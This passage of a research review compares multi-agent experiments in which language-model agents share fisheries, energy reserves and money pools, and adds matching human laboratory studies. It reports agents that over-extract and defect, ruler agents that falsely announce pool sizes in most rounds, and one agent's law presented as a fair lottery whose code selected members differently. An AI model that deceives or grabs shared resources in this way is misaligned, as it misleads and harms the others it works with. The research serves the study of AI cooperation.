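| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as they needed, and depleted it when it couldn't. At the slowest regrowth rate, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve empty or nearly empty.

They could have avoided this with a small sacrifice. In the worst case, the shortfall was 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh for each agent, less than 5% of the 10 kWh each used at night. An agent could switch off some equipment or draw less from the reserve and take the rest from the utility grid. Instead, the agents met nearly all their demand at first, and over 90% of the emergency energy they took from the grid came in the second half of the 24 rounds.

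Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion, because the researchers had instructed the agents to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players in the same situation would preserve the reserve if their discount factor were 0.95. At 0.90, they would deplete it about as much as the models did. The models behaved like impatient players, but the experiment can't show whether they gave the future too little weight, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate.

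Asking for more reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't significantly change the results for the other two models. The agents couldn't see one another's withdrawals, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular agent. GovSim let agents talk and monitor one another, so these results don't show how the same models would do there.

### Choosing to live with sanctions

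In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. If all seven were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

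All agents also had 20 further tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could use on one another. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took away three. The design followed an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues, which provides the comparison in the first row:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
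| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Its explanations often included the argument that keeping its tokens maximised its own payoff.

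People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often. This affects welfare because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without sanctions, agents who all contribute nothing earn 40 each, and every token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. GPT-4o-mini's contributions should therefore have brought its agents about 48.9 each, but they earned 41.4 because punishment used up most of the gain. With o3-mini at high effort, agents earned less than if they had all contributed nothing and used no sanctions. That result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview.

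Models that contributed a lot also tended to choose the sanctioning group, but this doesn't prove that sanctions made them contribute. A cooperative model might have done both anyway, and the main experiment was never run without the sanctioning option.

Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games. On average, versions designed to reason at length were no further from the best outcome for the group than other versions. Larger models came closer, as did models prompted to think about what others believed.

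One of the six games was a commons. Ten agents could each take up to 10 units from a stock of 100, and whatever they left tripled and was split equally among them. Each agent would end with 30 units if nobody took anything and 10 if everyone took the maximum, but an agent got back only 0.3 units for each unit it left. Only 0.5% of play in this game came close to the best outcome for the group. In another version, agents could fine members of their own group of five, but not the five agents in the other group, who shared the same stock. On average, agents took slightly more in this version.

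### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The broadest comparison of remedies is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of the others in four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
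- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits them all.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each name a price between $2 and $5, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

In games played only once, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

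The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. In the table, a score of 0 means agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which more successful models replaced less successful ones.

| Mechanism | Average score | Lowest to highest model | Average after selection |
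|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with partners' recent actions | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.40 | – |
| Reputation, with fuller histories | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.14 | 1.00 |

These differences are striking because, in theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation.

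In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and agents could see the last three rounds. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat can both sustain cooperation in this game if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so 80% was more than enough. Agents that kept meeting the same partners usually cooperated.

Reputation worked much less well. Agents changed partners every round and could see how a new partner had behaved. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The average score was even lower when agents could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, though the margins of error overlap.

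Agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Mediators scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to them, even when a sound plan had won the vote.

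Contracts produced the highest average score but also large inequalities. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without making payments. Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A contract can lead agents to cooperate while one of them takes most of the gain. Payments were automatic and enforcement was free, so the experiment tests whether models can agree on a good contract but not whether they would honour one.

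### Why selection helped

Tewolde and colleagues tested how competition would affect cooperation. They started with equal shares of the six models and used a version of the replicator equation to increase the shares of those that earned more, which represents users switching to more successful models. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with defectors and disappeared from the population. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as standard theory predicts.

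With a mechanism, the same process rewards cooperation. Suppose half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma delegate to a mediator, which cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. The other half always defect. Delegators earn 2 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet a defector, averaging 1.5, while defectors always earn 1. Copying success therefore spreads delegation. Without the mediator, if the first half simply cooperated, they would average 1 and the defectors 2, so copying success would spread defection.

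Selection also reduced the shares of models that used the mechanisms badly, which left the others with better partners, but no individual model became more cooperative. The researchers ran each combination only three times in the original games and calculated the final scores of 0.99 and 1.00 from those results. The scores show that none of these six models could profit by undermining cooperation once the mechanism was in place. A new model, or one that a user had tuned to exploit contracts, might still do so.

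### Learning from successful agents

This kind of selection changes which models people use, but the models don't learn from one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let new agents read the strategies of successful ones. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units and wrote a strategy for a donation game in which recipients received twice what donors gave up. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

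Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations. Their strategies accumulated ways to punish free-riders, such as checking how a recipient had treated others. They did even better when they could spend resources to punish one another. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little sustained improvement, and GPT-4o became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the first strategies it wrote.

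The successful runs suggest that language models can build cooperation on reputation, which most of the agents in CoopEval failed to do. But the cooperation may not come from copying successful strategies, because a model may drift towards generosity when it rewrites a strategy, whatever had succeeded before. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this weakness. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also notes it, and includes a comparison without selection in its own experiment to measure such drift.

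Agents can also learn a norm directly from the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite simulations by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed social norms through repeated interaction. In GovSim, the agreed catch limits served as norms. Piatti and colleagues tested how well these limits held by letting four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch, the others objected, and it reduced its catches to match theirs. But across all runs with a newcomer, the resource survived in five of 15 instead of eight, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 to about 35 tons. The difference in survival could be due to chance, but the norm didn't reliably protect the stock.

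### Imitation among hundreds of agents

Copying success produced much worse results in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and then turn them into code, so that large populations could be simulated without consulting a model in every round. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and others for a selfish one.

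Each of 512 simulated users ran one of these strategies in groups of 4 or 64. After every four games, each user compared earnings with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: users with collective prompts | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with collective prompts | Groups of 64: welfare |
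|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to the chance that cooperators are grouped together. If half the population uses collective prompts, the other three members of a group of four will all be collective one time in eight. Such groups do well, and others copy them. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all collective is practically zero, so selfish members nearly always benefit from everyone else's restraint.

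The temptation to defect also grows with group size. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 loses a net 0.50 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but they also occur together on Hardin's pasture, where each herder's share of the damage shrinks as the number of herders grows.

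Even when all 64 members of a group used a Gemini strategy from a collective prompt, welfare in the common-pool game reached only about 50%.

Agents in these games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They couldn't talk, recognise a defector or make a contract. The contrast with CoopEval suggests that competition for payoffs can strengthen cooperation if a mechanism already makes cooperation advantageous, and can destroy it if there is no such mechanism. Selection between groups may be an alternative. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became uncooperative when individual agents competed but remained cooperative when groups competed.

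### Calculation or habit

Huynh and colleagues tested whether models cooperate because doing so increases their payoff. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units between them, so a fair share is 20 each. In each round, a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group misses the target, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p.

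If the risk p is 0.9, players who all contribute their fair share keep 20, while players who contribute nothing can expect to keep only 4. If p is 0.1, players who contribute nothing can expect to keep 36, so reaching the target isn't worth it. Four of the five models still contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution couldn't help anyone. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified the more profitable choice, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

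Such a habit works well until one partner breaks it. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached it. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the groups succeeded in 11 of 30 games.

Prompt wording strongly affected some of these results. Huynh and colleagues first removed loaded words such as "disaster", and most models still contributed at zero risk. When the prompt also said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini. But both models contributed about 20 when the risk was only 0.1, so the instruction didn't make them weigh the odds.

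The prompt's wording may explain an apparent conflict between two other studies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, and the models without special reasoning training cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, and nearly all of them defected in single games, with or without reasoning. The models and games also differed, so the wording is only one possible cause. Still, a cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing what goal the prompt gave the agents.

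Models may also recognise a game from their training text and repeat the standard answer. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training text. Defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in a repeated one are both textbook answers. Recall is less likely to explain the proposed contracts, which agents had to write for the particular game, or the energy reserve results, since the models would have done better there by following the usual advice about the commons.

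Rankings of models will date quickly because the models keep changing. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate in GovSim in 2024 and the lowest average score under repetition, mediators and contracts in CoopEval two years later. Many of the newer models in these experiments are small, inexpensive versions that companies might run in large numbers, and more capable ones are already available. Comparisons that keep the model the same and change only the communication, the mechanism or the scarcity of the resource are more likely to remain useful.

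## Language-model agents under leaders, kings and their own laws

The language-model agents described so far mostly had equal powers. Three studies from 2026 give some agents different kinds of authority over a shared resource. In AgentElect, a leader proposes a fishing policy that nobody has to follow. In SovSim, a boss or king takes from a shared pool after everyone else. In GovSim-SelfGovern, agents write binding laws, which are either passed by majority vote or decided by a single lawgiver.

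### Leaders who can only persuade

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentElect, which adds elections to the GovSim fishery. Most groups have eight agents, and a game lasts up to six months. The lake is the same size as before, but the fish left each month multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. At the average factor of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 tons from a full lake and it will refill by the next month.

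Four agents stand for election, each prompted with a personality that the voters can't see. An altruistic candidate puts others first, a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, an individualistic one cares only about its own catch, and a competitive one wants to beat the others. Each month the candidates publish policies, the remaining agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads. The leader sees what everyone caught, reports on it and opens the discussion, but can't fine anyone. Every agent still chooses its own catch in private.

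Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. Simple averages of their results for each model and setting give smaller gains, of about 43% and 58%. The gains vary widely, as the table below shows. The table also includes groups with a permanent prosocial leader for comparison. "Deceptive" means that the prompt allowed agents to conceal or manipulate information.

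| Model, group size and prompt | Months: no leader | Months: elected | Months: permanent prosocial | Tons caught: no leader | Tons caught: elected | Tons caught: permanent prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 118 | 179 | 221 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 118 | 168 | 197 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 153 | 178 | 173 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 127 | 133 | 166 |
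| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 161 | 173 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 100 | 134 | 135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 114 | 213 | 224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 129 | 206 | 211 |

Leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in the first month every time, and leaders extended survival the most in groups of this size. Even without a leader, Gemini's groups rarely ran out of fish, but they caught only about 20 to 25 tons a month from a lake that could usually supply 50. Elected leaders raised their total catch by 60% to 87% but hardly changed how long the fishery lasted, so comparing survival alone would not show this benefit.

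The leader's advice isn't binding, but in a repeated game like this one it can help by giving the group one target to agree on.

Whether the leader helps depends heavily on its personality. In seven of the eight settings, a permanent prosocial leader brought in a larger total catch than elected leaders did on average. Under a permanent competitive leader, the fishery nearly always collapsed in the first month. That leader had no more right to fish than anyone else, but its own catch averaged 23 to 65 tons a month, depending on the model and setting. It is useful to distinguish a coordinating leader, who helps the others agree on how much to take, from an extracting leader, who takes a large share itself.

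Elections mainly protect a group from getting the wrong kind of leader. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. Elected leaders raised the total catch by 16.7% and survival time by 35% compared with the average for permanent leaders of all four personalities.

Candidates who lose an election can still fish. When GPT-4.1 agents could deceive each other, competitive candidates in groups with one candidate of each personality took an average of 24 tons a month, and these groups lasted only 2.6 months. Defeated candidates also kept their influence in discussions, where other agents mentioned them or invited them to speak roughly as often as candidates with the winners' personality type.

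Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the candidates' own restraint. Leaderless groups consist entirely of neutral agents, while groups with elections include four agents with assigned personalities, some of which make them fish less. Faulkner and colleagues didn't test the same mix of personalities without a leader. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader allow a cleaner comparison because only one agent differs, and their results are good.

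### Rulers who take last

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent a better position from which to take, and no new way to help. SovSim, which adapts a laboratory experiment with people, has four agents, all copies of the same model. They share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can't talk to each other. There are four versions:

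- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- **King:** three peasants choose first, up to $30 each. The king can then take everything that remains.
- **Lying king:** the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false.

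An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Taking one more dollar therefore earns it about 8 cents and costs each of the other three agents 25 cents. The group can take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it.

The table gives the survival rate for each model, as a percentage of five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Lying king |
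|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

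In Borah's main analysis, which used the first six models, survival was on average 53% lower under a boss than among equals, 77% lower under a king and 87% lower under a lying king. Across all eleven models, the reductions were 35%, 73% and 87%.

Each survival rate comes from only five runs, so 40% means two runs out of five, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The runs also used settings that make a model's answers as predictable as possible, so some were nearly identical and added little information. The difference between equals and kings is still too large and too common across models to be chance, but the table doesn't provide enough evidence to rank the models that fall between 0% and 100%.

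Even a selfish king should wait until the last round to empty the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each from a full pool of $120, leaving $84. If the king takes $24, it earns 8 + 15 = $23, and the pool recovers to $120. If it takes all $84, it earns $28, but the game ends. The king gains $5 by emptying the pool and gives up about $23 in each of the remaining rounds.

GPT-4o's kings came close to this strategy. In a typical run that Borah describes, the king took about $15 to $20 a round and then about $75 in the last one. GPT-4o-mini's kings considered only the current round. In one run, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72, which brought the pool below the $12 limit. Yet when Borah separately tested the same model on calculating a sustainable amount, it always chose one.

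Peasants can also destroy the pool because they fear the king will take whatever they leave. A peasant who expects this does best by taking the full $30. Peasants run by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned this way. A king who intended to show restraint couldn't reassure them, since the agents can't communicate.

Borah found that the pool collapsed sooner in models whose rulers took a larger share of what the others left. The correlation is −0.93 for the first six models and −0.86 for all eleven, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is consistent with rulers causing the collapse, but part of the correlation is automatic, because a king who takes everything in the first round both scores 100% on extraction and ends the game. With o4-mini, the peasants under a king also took more than a sustainable share in every round, so the king wasn't solely to blame.

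The comparison between bosses and kings is better evidence, because the two versions differ mainly in the limit on what the ruler can take. For the first six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. When Borah matched the runs in pairs, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 of 30 pairs and longer under the king in one.

A group with a boss can survive and still be unfair. With GPT-5 agents, the boss took about $30 every round, and the workers kept the pool full by taking only about $9 each. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker earns $18.75.

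The first six models' kings announced a false amount in 94% of rounds, usually one that was too low, which encouraged the peasants to take less. Under these lying kings, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 under an ordinary king, but the difference was not statistically significant. The kings did take a significantly larger share of what remained, and earnings became less equal.

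The word "king" might have encouraged the models to play a greedy character. Borah tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by replacing the titles with neutral labels, and the results hardly changed.

### Agents who write the law

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents set limits for one another and enforce them, whereas a coordinating leader can't enforce a limit and SovSim's rulers can't set one for anyone else. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five copies of a model share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After fishing and talking, they can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, fine violators, move savings between agents, fill or spend a common treasury, or remove a member. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the fishery and shows voters a summary of the law and the law's immediate effects. A law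 that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or change it.

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and dies out of the game if its catch and savings fall short. Together, the five need 35. Rehm tested three lakes:

- **Abundant:** the lake can supply 50 units a round.
- **Strained:** the supply falls to 32.5, but the agents can make up the difference if they save some of the early surplus.
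- **Scarce:** the supply falls to 28, which is enough for four agents.

The main measure is intact survival, Rehm's term for the share of runs that reach round 12 without anyone starving. On the abundant lake, it was 52.5% when agents could only talk and 75% when they could also pass laws, with 40 runs of each kind, five for each of eight models. If laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six comparisons of this type, which makes a lucky result more likely. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21% (p = .211), so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established. Five of the eight models did better with laws, while Mistral Small 4 did worse.

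Laws made almost no difference on the other two lakes. Intact survival stayed at 5% on the strained lake and rose from 0% to 2.5% (one run in 40) on the scarce one.

Rehm then tried three changes separately on the scarce lake: letting one agent pass laws without a vote, letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting, and starting the treasury with 100 units. The last column of the table is calculated from Rehm's averages.

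| Scarce lake | Reached round 12 without starvation | Reached round 12 at all | Average members left in groups that reached round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Single lawgiver | 15% | 27.5% | 1.7 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 2.2 |
| Majority vote with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 4.3 |

Groups with extended reasoning and groups with the treasury survived intact at the same rate, but in very different ways. A group counts as intact if nobody starved, even if it expelled most of its members. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five.

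The treasury helps so much because its 100 units can cover the scarce lake's shortfall for 14 rounds. When the lake is full, it supplies 7 units a round less than five agents need. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, and most groups failed even with this help. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, but five of the eight models never succeeded.

The single lawgiver did not have to win votes, and every removal law it proposed took effect. Yet lawgivers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed one, and none of their groups survived intact. Lawgivers also passed an average of only 3.3 laws per run, against 10.6 when agents reasoned at length and voted. Rehm points out that this makes it impossible to tell whether concentrated power failed or the lawgivers did too little. The improvement from 2.5% to 15% could also be due to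 chance (p = .062). A lawgiver that reasons at length would be a useful further test.

The good result for reasoning seems to conflict with Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding that reasoning models contributed less to a common fund, but the tasks differed. Their agents had to decide whether to give up tokens, while Rehm's had to notice that the lake couldn't support everyone and design a law in time.

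### Why voters won't remove anyone

On the scarce lake, removing one member would reduce the group's needs to 28 units, exactly what a full lake can supply. The agents often proposed removing members but rarely voted for it. Across all three lakes, catch limits passed 35% of the time, compared with 1.6% for removal laws whose preview named the members to be removed.

One reason is that the proposals were too drastic. On the scarce lake, 91 of the 118 proposed removal laws that named members would have removed at least two at once. Agents voted for laws that would remove them 6% of the time and for laws that would spare them 18% of the time. At those rates, a law removing two of the five agents would get an average of 0.66 votes (2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.18), well short of the majority it needs.

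Self-interest clearly explains some of the opposition to removal laws, but not all of it, since even the agents who would have stayed usually voted no. Almost all removal laws were general rules, so an author might not know whom its law would remove until the preview appeared. In votes on the scarce lake without extended reasoning, authors supported their own removal laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it listed the author.

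Only one of the 91 laws passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed it after the stock had fallen very low, and it removed four of the five members, including its author. Three of those four voted for it. Among the runs with ordinary majority voting on the scarce lake, this was the only one in which nobody starved, so the 2.5% in the table represents a community with one member left. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code selected members by how long they had been active, and voters saw a summary instead of the code.

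Rehm next isolated the effect of the ballot itself by taking one law from an earlier run and changing when it would remove someone and whether the ballot named that agent. These were single votes outside the game. The share of votes in favour was roughly as follows:

| | Removal now | Removal in a later round |
|---|---|---|
| **Ballot names the agent** | 9% | 33% |
| **Ballot does not name the agent** | 15% | 55% |

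Many voters were aware of what the delayed law would do. Even when the ballot named no one, two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the full code lowered support for both immediate and delayed removal, but the gap between the two remained.

Naming the person to be removed on the ballot matters mostly because voters learn whether they are at risk. With delayed removal, support fell by 39 percentage points when the ballot named the voter and by only 5.5 points when it named someone else. The effect of delay is harder to interpret. Rehm takes it as a sign that the form of a choice matters more than its consequences, but preferring delay can be reasonable, because a law that removes someone only in a future crisis might never remove anyone. Only 24 of the 66 delayed removal laws that agents passed came from runs that later removed a member.

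However, groups that waited longer to remove a member fared worse. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. The sample is small, and the groups that acted early may have been better run in other ways.

Votes also depended strongly on the instructions. In another set of single votes, agents facing fatal scarcity accepted their own removal 34% of the time. That rose to 91% after a note that praised hard rules and trust in the community, and fell to 2.5% after a note telling them to act in their own interest. The first note comes close to telling agents how to vote, so the 91% isn't evidence of a settled willingness to sacrifice themselves.

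### What separates helpful from harmful authority

A leader's power over the stock matters more than whether the group has a leader. AgentElect's prosocial leaders gave others a target and took little themselves. SovSim's rulers couldn't set limits, punish anyone or, in most versions, even speak, so they could use their position only to take from the stock. Borah's results are therefore strong evidence against unlimited extraction rights, but not against the paid supervisor in Hooper and colleagues' theory, who monitors members and punishes defectors. AgentElect's competitive leaders show that a formal role as coordinator isn't enough either, because a leader who can take most of the lake's stock may do so.

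The power to remove a leader seems to help mainly when the leader is bad. AgentElect's voters could choose someone else every month. SovSim's peasants could not replace their king and could protect themselves only by taking the money first. In GovSim-SelfGovern, no law could remove the single lawgiver. But none of the studies changed only this feature. A version of SovSim in which peasants could replace the king after each round would show whether the threat of removal restrains a ruler, and whether fear still drives peasants to grab the pool when they have that power.

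A leader has a much harder task when there isn't enough for everyone, even if the leader is restrained and the group can remove them. SovSim's pool could support all four agents indefinitely, so its collapses were avoidable. On Rehm's scarce lake, equal restraint couldn't keep all five agents alive without savings, so the agents had to find outside resources or decide who would lose out. They were much better at agreeing on limits for everyone than at making that choice. This is a reason to build up a reserve while the resource is still plentiful, although Rehm's agents were given theirs at the start and didn't have to save it.

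These conclusions apply to a limited range of models. AgentElect used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GovSim-SelfGovern used the newest set, which also included Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3. None of the three studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026. It would be risky to assume that those would do better, because in SovSim GPT-5's pool collapsed under a king in every run, while the older GPT-4o's never did. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, so GPT-4o's restrained kings ruled only peasants that were equally inclined to restraint, and nobody knows how those kings would have treated greedier peasants.

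## Experiments with people and evidence from real commons

Researchers have tested people in many of the same dilemmas as the simulated agents, sometimes under nearly identical rules. But people usually cooperate more than self-interest predicts, even without an institution. Experiments with people therefore show whether a remedy improves on partial cooperation, not whether it can get a group out of general defection.

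### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reports the experiment that Borah later adapted for language models. Undergraduates at two American universities played in anonymous groups of four, with the same $120 pool and payoffs as Borah's agents. But the pool didn't regrow, and each group played only once.

If nobody takes anything, each player earns $30. If one ordinary player takes the $30 maximum and the others take nothing, that player ends with $32.50. A king has no limit and, if the peasants took nothing, can take all $120 and earn $40, leaving the peasants with nothing. This extra power raises the gain from taking the maximum from $2.50 to $10 and the possible loss to the group from $20 to $80.

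The researchers also ran a version in which players started with $10 each and could contribute to a fund that tripled their money. A king could take from this fund. In both versions, a group's total earnings could range from $40 to $120. The table compares these earnings with those of groups of equals.

| Who moves last | Common pool: groups | Common pool: earnings | Contributed fund: groups | Contributed fund: earnings |
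|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equals) | 9 | – | 8 | – |
| Boss, with the same limits as the others | 8 | No significant difference (p = .71) | 7 | Lower (p = .05) |
| King | 19 | Lower (p < .01) | 19 | Lower (p < .01) |

Purely self-interested players would have ended at $40 in every version. Groups of equals earned well above that, while groups with a king over a common pool came closest to $40, partly because the peasants left less in the pool than equals did (p = .02). Restraint didn't reliably protect the peasants either, since how much the first three players gave or left had no significant effect on what the last one did.

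Kings did more damage to the common pool than to the contributed fund (p = .04). The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that kings do harm in general, because the researchers doubled the number of king groups after noticing the difference, and adding data in response to a result makes false positives more likely. Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, attribute the difference to reciprocity. The king may feel less obliged to a peasant who only left shared money in the pool than to one who gave something up to contribute. Theories in which people care only about how fair the final split is can't explain the difference, because both games allow the same splits.

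In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024), one player had better information than the others and could take what they had provided or left. Even with repeated play, these groups did worse than groups of equals, especially when the resource was a common pool. In that version the powerful player also earned more than the others.

Experiments with people and with language models therefore gave similar results for kings. The results for bosses may differ, since bosses roughly halved the survival rate in Borah's main analysis but did no detectable harm to the students' common pool. But the human experiment had only eight or nine groups on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

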